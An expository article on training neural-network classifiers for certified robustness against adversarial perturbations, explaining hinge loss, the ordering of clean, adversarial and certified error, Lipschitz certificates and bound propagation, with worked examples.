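# Hinge-loss training for certified robustness, and what generalisation bounds on certified risk say about adversarial risk

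## What do clean, adversarial and certified risk measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is certifiably robust at an input when a computation proves that no small change to that input can alter its correct answer. Such proofs matter because image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often misclassify copies that viewers can't tell from the originals. Certified training looks for parameters with which the proof succeeds on as many training examples as possible. One objective it can use is the hinge loss, a penalty that is zero once the correct class scores higher than every other class by a large enough margin. How good the resulting classifier is depends on which of at least four kinds of error one counts.

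### Scores, perturbations and margins

A neural network classifier turns an input x, a list of numbers, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of its worst failures to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks with a malicious change to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

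In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) defines an adversarial example for an input x with true label y as a point x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. The definition depends on the norm ‖·‖ and the radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so an adversary may alter every pixel at once as long as none changes by more than ε. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation set B(x) contains every point the adversary may choose, including x itself. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, one of the settings Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use is an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. That radius is two steps on the usual 256-level scale of each colour channel. No norm captures human perception exactly,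 as Zhao points out, so every statement about robustness is relative to the chosen set B(x).

The margin M(x, y) is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, and a tie counts as an error here. The worst-case margin W(x, y) is the smallest value of M(x′, y) over all x′ in B(x). If W is positive, the classifier is right under every allowed perturbation of x.

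A linear classifier with two classes shows the difference between M and W. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the margin be y(w·x), where w is a list of weights. The most harmful ℓ∞ perturbation shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total reduction of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and a radius ε of 0.1, each coordinate lowers the margin by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1. An input with a margin of 0.8 then has a worst-case margin of −0.2.

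### Four errors and their order

W has a closed form for a linear classifier, but no known method computes it efficiently for a deep network. Researchers instead bound it from above with attacks and from below with certificates. An attack searches B(x) for a damaging point, and A(x, y) is the margin at the worst point it finds. A certificate computes a lower bound on W(x, y), called the certified margin C(x, y), usually by pushing bounds on the input through the network layer by layer. Each of the four margins gives a zero-one error, which is 1 when the margin is zero or less and 0 otherwise.

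| Error | Equals 1 when | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | M(x, y) ≤ 0 | one run of the network |
| Attack | A(x, y) ≤ 0 | a search inside B(x) |
| Adversarial | W(x, y) ≤ 0 | an exact minimum over B(x) |
| Certified | C(x, y) ≤ 0 | a valid lower bound on that minimum |

The four margins stand in a fixed order. The certified margin is by construction no larger than the true minimum, so C ≤ W. The attack's point lies in B(x), and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members, so W ≤ A. Finally, if the attack also tries the unperturbed input and keeps the worst point it has seen, then A ≤ M. Together,

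C(x, y) ≤ W(x, y) ≤ A(x, y) ≤ M(x, y).

A smaller margin can only turn a 0 into a 1, so the errors line up the other way round:

clean error ≤ attack error ≤ adversarial error ≤ certified error.

An attack that reports only the final point of its search may start from an input x that the network misclassifies, cross the decision boundary and end at a point that the network classifies correctly. Clean error would count that input, but attack error would miss it. Adding x to the attack's list of candidates fixes this and requires only one extra evaluation.

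The inequalities hold at each input, so the ordering of the four errors also holds on average, as long as all four are averaged over the same data or the same distribution. The empirical risk is the mean error over a given sample, and the population risk is the expected error on a fresh pair (x, y) from the distribution that produced the sample. Users of the classifier care about the population risk, but nobody can compute it because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk on the training sample tends to be lower than the population risk, because training picked the parameters to fit those examples. A test sample that played no part in training or model selection gives an unbiased estimate of the population risk.

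Suppose a laboratory tests a network on 100 held-out images. It misclassifies 10 of them as they stand. An attack that includes the clean input breaks 30, among them the original 10. A verifier fails to certify 45, among them all 30 that the attack broke. The images then fall into four groups:

- 10 that the network gets wrong without any help from an adversary;
- 20 that it gets right until the attack alters them;
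- 15 that the attack could not break and the verifier could not certify;
- 55 with a proof of robustness.

Adversarial error on this sample lies between 30% and 45%, depending on how many of the 15 undecided images have adversarial examples. If none do, the attack found every vulnerable image and the certified error is 15 points too high. If all do, the certified error is exact and the attack missed 15 of the 45 vulnerable images. A stronger attack or a tighter verifier could narrow the interval, but these two measurements don't show which is worth building.

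The interval also applies only to this sample. With 100 independent images, a measured rate of 45% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the population adversarial risk could be somewhat above 45% by chance alone.

### What a certificate does and does not establish

The step C ≤ W requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies an input for which an adversarial example exists. A verifier is complete if every input for which it returns "not verified" has an adversarial example. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), counts certifying a robust input as a true positive, so soundness excludes false positives and completeness excludes false negatives. With a verifier that is both sound and complete, certified error equals adversarial error, and the 15 undecided images would no longer be undecided. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify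 an input, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

Soundness also provides a test of the software. If the attack succeeds on even one certified image, the certificate or its implementation must be wrong.

Li and colleagues include verifiers with a probabilistic guarantee, which fail to reject a vulnerable input with probability at most a small α, such as 0.1%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, has certificates of this kind. For these certificates, the inequality between adversarial and certified error holds up to that failure probability, so a careful statement of the risk must include α.

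Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. Heavy data augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool, with no way to prove that it is. A linear classifier can be certifiable without being robust. The formula above gives its worst-case margin exactly, so C = W at every input. But if its margins are small, as they are for the linear classifier with a thousand small weights, it has almost no robustness to certify and an adversary can easily fool it.

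Certified error depends on the verifier as well as the network. Li and colleagues report that complete verification can certify high robustness for small networks trained only to resist attacks, where most incomplete verifiers cannot. The networks and their adversarial error are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the verifier. Two published certified errors are therefore comparable only if the verifiers are of similar strength.

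Brau and colleagues call a classifier robust at x if its prediction stays the same throughout B(x), whether or not it matches the true label. A certificate in this sense can therefore accompany a wrong answer. For example, a network that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog may provably classify every nearby picture as a dog too. The certified margin C(x, y) uses the true label y, so a misclassified input has M ≤ 0 and therefore C ≤ 0. The 10 misclassified images in the example count as certified errors however stable their predictions are. For a new, unlabelled picture, a certificate can establish at most that the prediction is stable. The chance that it is also correct has to come from a statement about risk.

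### Why usable certificates are conservative

Using a complete verifier everywhere would be simplest, but the ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in the networks that verifiers handle, makes this computationally hard. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it passes a positive value through unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function on the corresponding region of inputs, and searching that region for an error is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But n units can split the problem into 2ⁿ linear programs, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*. They tested their method on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each had 300 ReLUs, which is small by current standards but allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.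 Their algorithm still proved several properties of these networks because it could leave most units unsplit.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would give one for every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired it. In their version, the difficulty comes from choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs is bounded, and it is already NP-hard for networks with just one layer. Strictly, NP-completeness applies to searching for a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, so *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes it as coNP-complete.

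*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the hardness of verification by building a network from a logical formula. The formula has m clauses, each an "or" of three true-or-false statements, and the network has four ReLUs per clause and inputs between 0 and 1. The network's largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of truth values leaves unsatisfied. Proving that the output always stays below m/3 therefore proves that the formula has no solution, and deciding whether such formulas have solutions is the standard NP-complete problem. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, adding a small amount of random noise to every weight and bias does not make the worst case easy. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and many are not,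 including the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified.

Small depth or few inputs would help, but image classifiers have neither. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per hidden layer and d inputs, where d = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Such a network can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and listing them all is essentially the best general method under a common assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability.

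Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. For the ℓ1 norm, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) rules out any polynomial-time guarantee better than a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case results too, but they explain why verifiers that run quickly on every network lose tightness. Their C may be well below W, in which case robust inputs are counted as certified errors. Researchers do use complete verifiers for the final evaluation of a network, but Kaulen and colleagues observe that these often cannot solve hard instances within a reasonable computing budget. An input on which the verifier runs out of time has no proof and counts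 as uncertified.

### What the two kinds of training minimise

Robust training aims to minimise the expected worst-case loss, which is the largest loss over B(x), averaged over the data. Computing that largest loss is as hard as exact verification, so training has to approximate it.

Adversarial training runs an attack on each example and minimises the loss at the point the attack finds. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training, in its original form, feeds the certified margin into the loss function and so minimises an upper bound. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the order of the margins gives

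max(0, 1 − A) ≤ max(0, 1 − W) ≤ max(0, 1 − C).

For an input with A = 1.2, W = −0.1 and C = −0.6, the attack's loss is 0, the true worst-case loss is 1.1 and the certified loss is 1.6. Adversarial training makes no further correction for this input, although an adversarial example exists. Certified training keeps adjusting the parameters until C reaches 1, when W is also at least 1.

Networks from adversarial training usually resist attacks well, but Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* that they remain hard to certify and sometimes fail against stronger attacks. Certified training penalises both the network's vulnerability and the looseness of the bound. When the bound is imprecise, this restricts the network so heavily that its clean accuracy suffers.

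The best current methods therefore mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises α times the certified loss plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls such mixtures unsound but favourable. They are unsound because the mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. For the input above, with α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.8 and the true worst-case loss is 1.1. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust. Any guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network, and it is valid whatever loss was used in training.

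Each example's certified error jumps from 0 to 1 at a margin of zero and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Training therefore needs a substitute loss, which raises the question of why that loss should be the hinge. A second question is what a guarantee on certified risk implies about adversarial errors on unseen data, since a verifier can only check the inputs it is given.

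## Why use the hinge loss to train for robustness?

The zero-one error is constant on either side of its jump at a margin of zero. Its derivative is therefore zero whether the network misclassifies an example by 0.01 or by 100, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) replaces the step in the zero-one error with a slope. It is at least 1 when the margin m is zero or negative and is never below 0, so the average hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate. For example, if the average over 1,000 examples is 0.2, at most 200 of them have a margin of zero or less. The hinge loss bounds clean error when applied to the clean margin M, and it bounds certified error, which is at least the adversarial error, when applied to the certified margin C.

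The hinge loss can be a loose upper bound on the error whether the margin is positive or negative. An example with a margin of 0.4 has a hinge loss of 0.6 although it is not an error, and an example with a margin of −9 has a hinge loss of 10 although it is only one error.

### From the largest loss to the smallest margin

Robust training needs the largest loss over the perturbation set B(x), and for a loss that depends only on the margin this reduces to a question about margins. Let φ be any non-increasing function, so that a larger margin never costs more. Then

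max φ(M(x′, y)) over x′ in B(x) = φ(W(x, y)),

where W is the worst-case margin. To see why, let x* be a point of B(x) with the smallest margin. Such a point exists because the scores are continuous and B(x) is closed and bounded. Every other point has a margin at least as large, so its loss is at most the loss at x*, which is φ(W). Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use this identity for two-class problems. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) relies on the same reasoning to replace the search for the highest loss with a search for the lowest output for the true class.

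The certified margin is at most W, and φ is non-increasing, so

φ(W(x, y)) ≤ φ(C(x, y)).

The first section gave this upper bound on the worst-case loss for the hinge, but it holds for every non-increasing loss, so the verifier does not depend on which one is used. If φ(0) is also at least 1, then φ(C) bounds the zero-one errors as well. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep networks on such a bound on the worst-case loss. The next section describes how they computed it.

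### What is particular to the hinge

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, also has the upper-bound property, so that property is not a reason to prefer the hinge. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), which decreases as the margin m grows, so the identity and the inequality both apply. At a margin of zero it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so it has to be divided by ln 2 to give an upper bound on the zero-one error.

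With three or more classes, cross-entropy depends on the true class's lead over every competitor, while the hinge depends only on the smallest lead. Verifiers often bound each lead separately, as Wong and Kolter do by solving one problem per competing class. Suppose the leads over two competitors are 1 + t and 1 − t, and the adversary can choose any t between −1 and 1. Each lead can fall to 0, but not both at once. The separate bounds give a worst-case hinge loss of 1, which is the true maximum. For cross-entropy they give ln 3, or about 1.10, while the true maximum is about 0.76. The separate bounds can also overestimate the worst case for hinge variants that add up a term for each competitor.

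The other differences come from the hinge's shape, which is two straight pieces with slope −1 below a margin of 1 and slope 0 above it. This shape makes the loss convex in the margin and often lets an optimiser solve the inner maximisation in closed form. The loss reaches zero only at a margin of 1, so training keeps increasing an example's margin after the answer is correct. Once an example reaches that margin, it contributes no gradient, and the updates come entirely from the examples that still fall short. The slope of cross-entropy never reaches zero. Its size at margin m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so cross-entropy keeps pushing on examples that the verifier has already certified.

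In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) choose the hinge loss because it pushes worst-case margins above zero and is convex. These properties make it suitable, but cross-entropy has them too.

The flat piece also hinders the many attacks that follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, because that gradient is zero for an example with a margin above 1. In *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) gave the flat piece a very small slope when they generated adversarial examples. This amounts to attacking the margin itself, which the identity above permits.

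### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes needs no upper bound, because its worst-case hinge loss has an exact formula. Let the margin be y(w·x + b), where b is a constant offset. A perturbation δ changes this margin by y(w·δ). The first section found the most harmful change for an ℓ∞ adversary, and the same argument works for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. If ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, then Hölder's inequality gives

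|w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent q is the dual of p. Some perturbation of length ε always reaches the limit with the sign that hurts, so the worst-case margin is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q. By the identity for non-increasing losses, the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q).

An ℓ2 adversary moves the input directly against w, and the relevant norm of w is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the relevant norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 adversary does best by putting its whole perturbation into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

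For example, let w = (3, 4), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, and take an input with a clean margin of 1.2. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 7.

| | Clean | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation | none | (−0.06, −0.08) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Reduction in margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Margin | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Zero-one error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither adversary can cause an error, but both can reduce the margin below the target of 1, so both worst-case hinge losses are positive. Against the ℓ2 adversary, the hinge loss becomes positive once ε exceeds 0.04, while an error becomes possible only at ε = 0.24.

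Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the corresponding formula for logistic regression, which uses the two-class cross-entropy. They stressed that the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss. Ordinary ℓ1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training objective whatever the margins are, but the effect of the term inside the loss shrinks as the margins grow. With the hinge, the term adds nothing to the loss of any example whose worst-case margin is at least 1.

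Goodfellow and colleagues saw a large practical difference between the two penalties on the MNIST handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results for their multilayer networks, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer kept the training error above 5% even with a coefficient of only 0.0025. The exact formula doesn't hold for those networks, so the experiment illustrates the point about where the penalty is placed but does not isolate it.

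### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss on clean training examples plus a penalty on the size of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to protection against a certain adversary. Their adversary perturbs the training set as a whole and has a single budget c for all n examples, so the lengths of the perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ may add up to at most c. For every choice of w and b,

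largest total hinge loss under perturbation = total clean hinge loss + c‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbations. Minimising one side therefore minimises the other.

The theorem assumes that the training data are non-separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. A misclassified example lies on the sloping piece of the hinge, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖. Splitting the budget cannot do better, since the hinge is nowhere steeper than 1. With separable data, the adversary may have to use part of the budget crossing the flat piece, where the loss does not change. If the training set contained only the example in the table, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.3, while the formula gives 0 + 0.5. The right-hand side is then only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues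 point out that this always happens with some popular extensions of the method, such as the Gaussian kernel, which maps the data into a space where they are separable.

The shared budget is also a substantial restriction. In adversarial risk, every input faces an adversary with its own full radius ε. Xu and colleagues regarded that model as too conservative for their purposes, because it lets the worst disturbance strike every training example at once. Their equivalence therefore doesn't make a support vector machine the minimiser of the usual robust training objective. There is still a one-sided relation, because adding a non-negative amount t inside the hinge raises it by at most t:

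average worst-case hinge loss ≤ average clean hinge loss + ε‖w‖_q.

A norm penalty with coefficient ε on the average loss, or nε on the total, thus gives an upper bound on the loss under an adversary with a separate budget for each example. It overestimates how much the adversary can add to the loss on examples that already exceed the required margin, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues describe weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training.

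The theorem uses the norm of w, while the textbook support vector machine uses its square. The two versions have the same solutions once the coefficient is adjusted, but the adjustment depends on the data, so only the theorem's coefficient can be read directly as a perturbation radius.

Xu and colleagues used the equivalence to explain why support vector machines generalise. They treated the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and showed that, as both sets grow, nearly every test example has a nearby training example with the same label. Their result covers errors on test inputs that no adversary has altered.

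### A convex program for networks with one hidden layer

For a linear classifier, the worst-case hinge loss is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is a global one. Adding even one hidden layer normally makes the loss non-convex, because the output weights then multiply functions of the hidden weights. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output computes Σ α_j max(0, u_j·x), where the α_j are the output weights and the u_j are the hidden weights.

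Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen found a way round this for clean training in 2020. Each hidden unit is active on some training examples and inactive on the others, and a fixed training set allows only finitely many such activation patterns. Their program gives each pattern its own weight vectors, one for units with positive output weights and one for units with negative output weights, and constrains these vectors to produce that pattern. The network's outputs on the training set are then linear in the unknowns. With a convex loss and a suitable weight penalty, the program has the same minimum as the original problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units always suffice for n training examples.

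An adversary complicates matters because a perturbation may switch a unit on or off. Bai and colleagues therefore require each unit to keep its activation pattern throughout the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ adversary, a unit with weight vector v must have an input at least ε‖v‖₁ away from zero at every training example, which is the dual-norm formula again. Around training example x_k, the network is then linear with some weight vector θ_k, and its worst-case hinge loss is

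max(0, 1 − y_k(θ_k·x_k) + ε‖θ_k‖₁).

This solves the inner maximisation exactly, so the formula gives the true worst-case loss on the training examples for the network that the program returns. But the program excludes networks with units that switch within the perturbation set, and the best robust network may be one of them. The program's minimum is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum of the full adversarial training problem. The two minima are equal when ε is zero.

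The number of patterns creates a second gap. It can grow exponentially with the rank of the data matrix, and even 40 points in the plane allow up to 11,239 patterns by the standard bound. Bai and colleagues therefore solve the program with a random sample of patterns. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), a longer follow-up, shows for clean training how many patterns make it unlikely that one more would lower the loss. For 600 examples, its formula gives about 12,000 patterns for at least 90% confidence that another pattern has at most a 10% chance of helping. This result does not directly bound the distance to the optimum over all patterns.

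The 2021 experiments used far fewer patterns. Bai and colleagues sampled 36 of them for 600 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, with each image shrunk to 147 numbers. They compared the result with ordinary adversarial training, using projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps inside the perturbation set. Under this attack, the convex method had 66.8% accuracy and adversarial training had 62.4%. The convex method also reached a lower training objective, 0.65 against 0.82, which indicates that gradient descent had missed a better network.

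On a medical dataset with five features per patient, the convex method had a higher objective than adversarial training (0.97 against 0.70), although its accuracy under attack was slightly better (75.7% against 74.0%). The restriction can therefore hurt the objective more than reliable optimisation helps it. All of these accuracies were measured using attacks, and the constraints on activation patterns cover only the training examples, so none of the accuracies is certified on test data.

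The convex approach does not require the hinge loss; the 2022 paper extends it to binary cross-entropy. The paper also distinguishes it from methods such as Wong and Kolter's, which use a convex relaxation to bound the inner maximisation but leave training non-convex.

Kuelbs and colleagues obtained an exact result by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic approximation, 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47. The network's output is then quadratic in the input, so there are no activation patterns to preserve. For an ℓ2 adversary, their convex program has the same minimum as adversarial training if the network is wide enough and each hidden weight vector has length 1. On a breast cancer dataset, their robust network was 76% accurate under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.9, while a conventionally trained network was 15% accurate. The theorem covers the ℓ2 training problem, so it does not guarantee the result against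 this ℓ∞ attack.

### What does a margin of 1 mean?

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies every margin by ten. The predictions don't change, so the decision boundary and the set of adversarial examples stay the same. But the hinge loss can change a lot. For an input with a clean margin of 0.12, it falls from 0.88 to 0.

Rescaling can still lower the hinge loss without improving robustness when the loss uses the worst-case margin. In the ℓ2 example, the worst-case margin was 0.7 and the hinge loss 0.3. Dividing w and the offset b by 0.7 raises the clean margin to about 1.71 and the adversary's reduction to about 0.71. The worst-case margin is now exactly 1 and the hinge loss is 0, but the input is still 0.24 from the decision boundary. Rescaling can bring the loss to 0 for any example with a positive worst-case margin. It cannot make a negative margin positive, and enlarging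 the scores increases the loss on such an example.

For a scale factor s > 0, the effect on the loss is

max(0, 1 − s·m) = s · max(0, 1/s − m).

If the size of a network's scores is not constrained, multiplying them by s > 1 therefore lowers the target margin to 1/s in the original units. Two equally robust networks can have different worst-case hinge losses, and a network with a lower loss may even be less robust than one with a higher loss. Cross-entropy is sensitive to scale in the same way.

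Constraining the weights ties the hinge loss's target margin to a distance in input space. If a linear classifier has ‖w‖₂ = 1, its margin on a correctly classified input equals the input's Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, so a margin of 1 is a distance of 1. The norm penalty in a support vector machine has a similar effect because it penalises enlarging w.

For deeper networks, a known Lipschitz constant can be used to convert a margin into a certified radius. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For ℓ2 perturbations, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius of a prediction as its margin (the gap between the two highest scores) divided by √2·L. If L = 1, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of about 0.71. Multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the radius stays the same.

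With L fixed at 1, certifying a radius of 0.1 requires a margin of only about 0.14. A hinge with its target at 1 requires a margin seven times as large, so it keeps penalising examples that are already certified at that radius. The target should therefore be the margin needed for the desired radius, plus any extra buffer. If the loss already uses the certified margin C for that radius, the threshold for certification is zero and the whole target of 1 is buffer. The size of that buffer in input units still depends on the network's scale.

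## How is a certified hinge loss computed for a neural network?

A certified hinge loss requires a lower bound C on the worst-case margin. Training requires evaluating C for every example at every step, and C must have a useful gradient with respect to the weights. Researchers have met these demands with Lipschitz constants, bounds on each hidden unit, and random noise.

### Bounding how fast the margin can fall

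Let F(x) be the list of scores, and suppose that an ℓ2 perturbation of length r changes F(x) by at most L·r in Euclidean distance. The true class's lead over a competitor shrinks fastest when its own score drops and the competitor's rises by the same amount. The squares of the two changes add up to at most (L·r)², so each change is then at most L·r/√2 and the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·r. This is true for every competitor, so

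C(x, y) = M(x, y) − √2·L·ε

is a certified margin. It is positive when ε is less than M/(√2·L), the certified radius from the previous section. With L = 1 and M = 0.5, the radius is 0.354.

Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss that penalises any shortfall from the required margin:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

This loss equals max(0, −C), so its target is C = 0 with no buffer, and it therefore does not bound the certified error. Suppose L = 1, M = 0.5 and ε = 0.36. The required margin is 0.509, so the certificate fails, but the loss is only 0.009. If every training example were like this, the average loss would be 0.009 and the certified error would be 100%.

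A buffer γ > 0 restores the upper bound:

max(0, 1 + (√2·L·ε − M)/γ).

This loss is at least 1 whenever C ≤ 0 and falls to zero when C reaches γ. With γ = 0.1, the example above has a loss of 1.09. The loss equals the unbuffered hinge at a larger radius, ε + γ/(√2·L), divided by γ. The unbuffered hinge at one radius, divided by γ, therefore bounds the certified error at a slightly smaller radius.

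The same certificate works with cross-entropy. Subtracting √2·L·ε from the true class's score reduces its lead over every other class by the most an adversary could, so the cross-entropy of the adjusted scores is an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy. GloRo instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. A prediction is certified when the extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary classification training also trains the network to make predictions that can be certified.

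### Where does the Lipschitz constant come from?

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU layer, the constant is 1.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius would be a quarter of what the true constant allows.

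Even the true Lipschitz constant L is often large in a conventionally trained network. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a standard ResNet-56 image classifier. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Such networks usually consist of layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of enforcing this limit. The first adds a penalty that pushes each weight matrix V towards VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix, but training usually only gets close to this condition, so the limit is not strictly enforced. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, for example by dividing a matrix by its spectral norm. The third restricts the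 optimiser to orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this certificate does not cover them unless their design is changed.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass, because the network already computes the margin. The certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way there; otherwise, the radius is shorter.

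### Interval arithmetic

Bound propagation bounds the outputs of each layer in turn over the perturbation set, instead of relying on one constant for all inputs. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit. If the input intervals of a linear layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output intervals have midpoints Vc + b and half-widths |V|r, where V is the weight matrix, b is the bias and |V| is the entrywise absolute value of V. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output.

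To get the certified margin C, we compute a lower bound on the true class's lead over each other class in this way and take the smallest. The certified hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − C). The whole calculation takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and automatic differentiation gives the gradient.

The weakness of intervals shows in a network with one input x, two identical hidden units and the margin

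M = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.5.

The two units always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 at every input. At x = 1 with ε = 0.6, each unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1.6. Interval arithmetic bounds the units separately, so it combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, even though no single input produces both. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.7. The certified hinge loss is therefore 1.7, while the exact worst-case hinge loss is 0.5.

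At ε = 0.2, each unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the bound is 0.1. This certifies the input, but the hinge loss is still 0.9 instead of 0.5. Training would therefore keep changing the network even though no adversary can affect its output.

### The linear relaxation

Linear relaxations keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. The unit is always active if l ≥ 0 and always inactive if u ≤ 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u, called unstable, needs an approximation. Wong and Kolter allow its output h to take any value in the triangle

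h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains the graph of the ReLU, so every output the real network can produce is also possible in the relaxed one. The smallest lead over a competing class in the relaxed network is therefore a lower bound on the smallest lead in the real one. This bound can be computed by solving a linear program, and the input is certified if the bound is positive for every competing class.

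In the example with ε = 0.6, both units are always active, so the program has h = x for each of them. The two terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is exact. The bound becomes loose only when the units are unstable. At ε = 1.5, x ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, and the upper edge of the triangle is (5/6)(x + 0.5). The program's minimum is at x = 0, with the first unit at 0 and the second at 5/12. This gives a bound of 0.5 − 5/12, or about 0.083, which still certifies the input. The interval bound is −2, which is too low to certify it.

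Solving these programs directly is too slow for training. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment that used 10,000 processor cores to bound every unit this way in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual problem, a maximisation in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They pick one solution by a fixed formula, which may not give the tightest bound.

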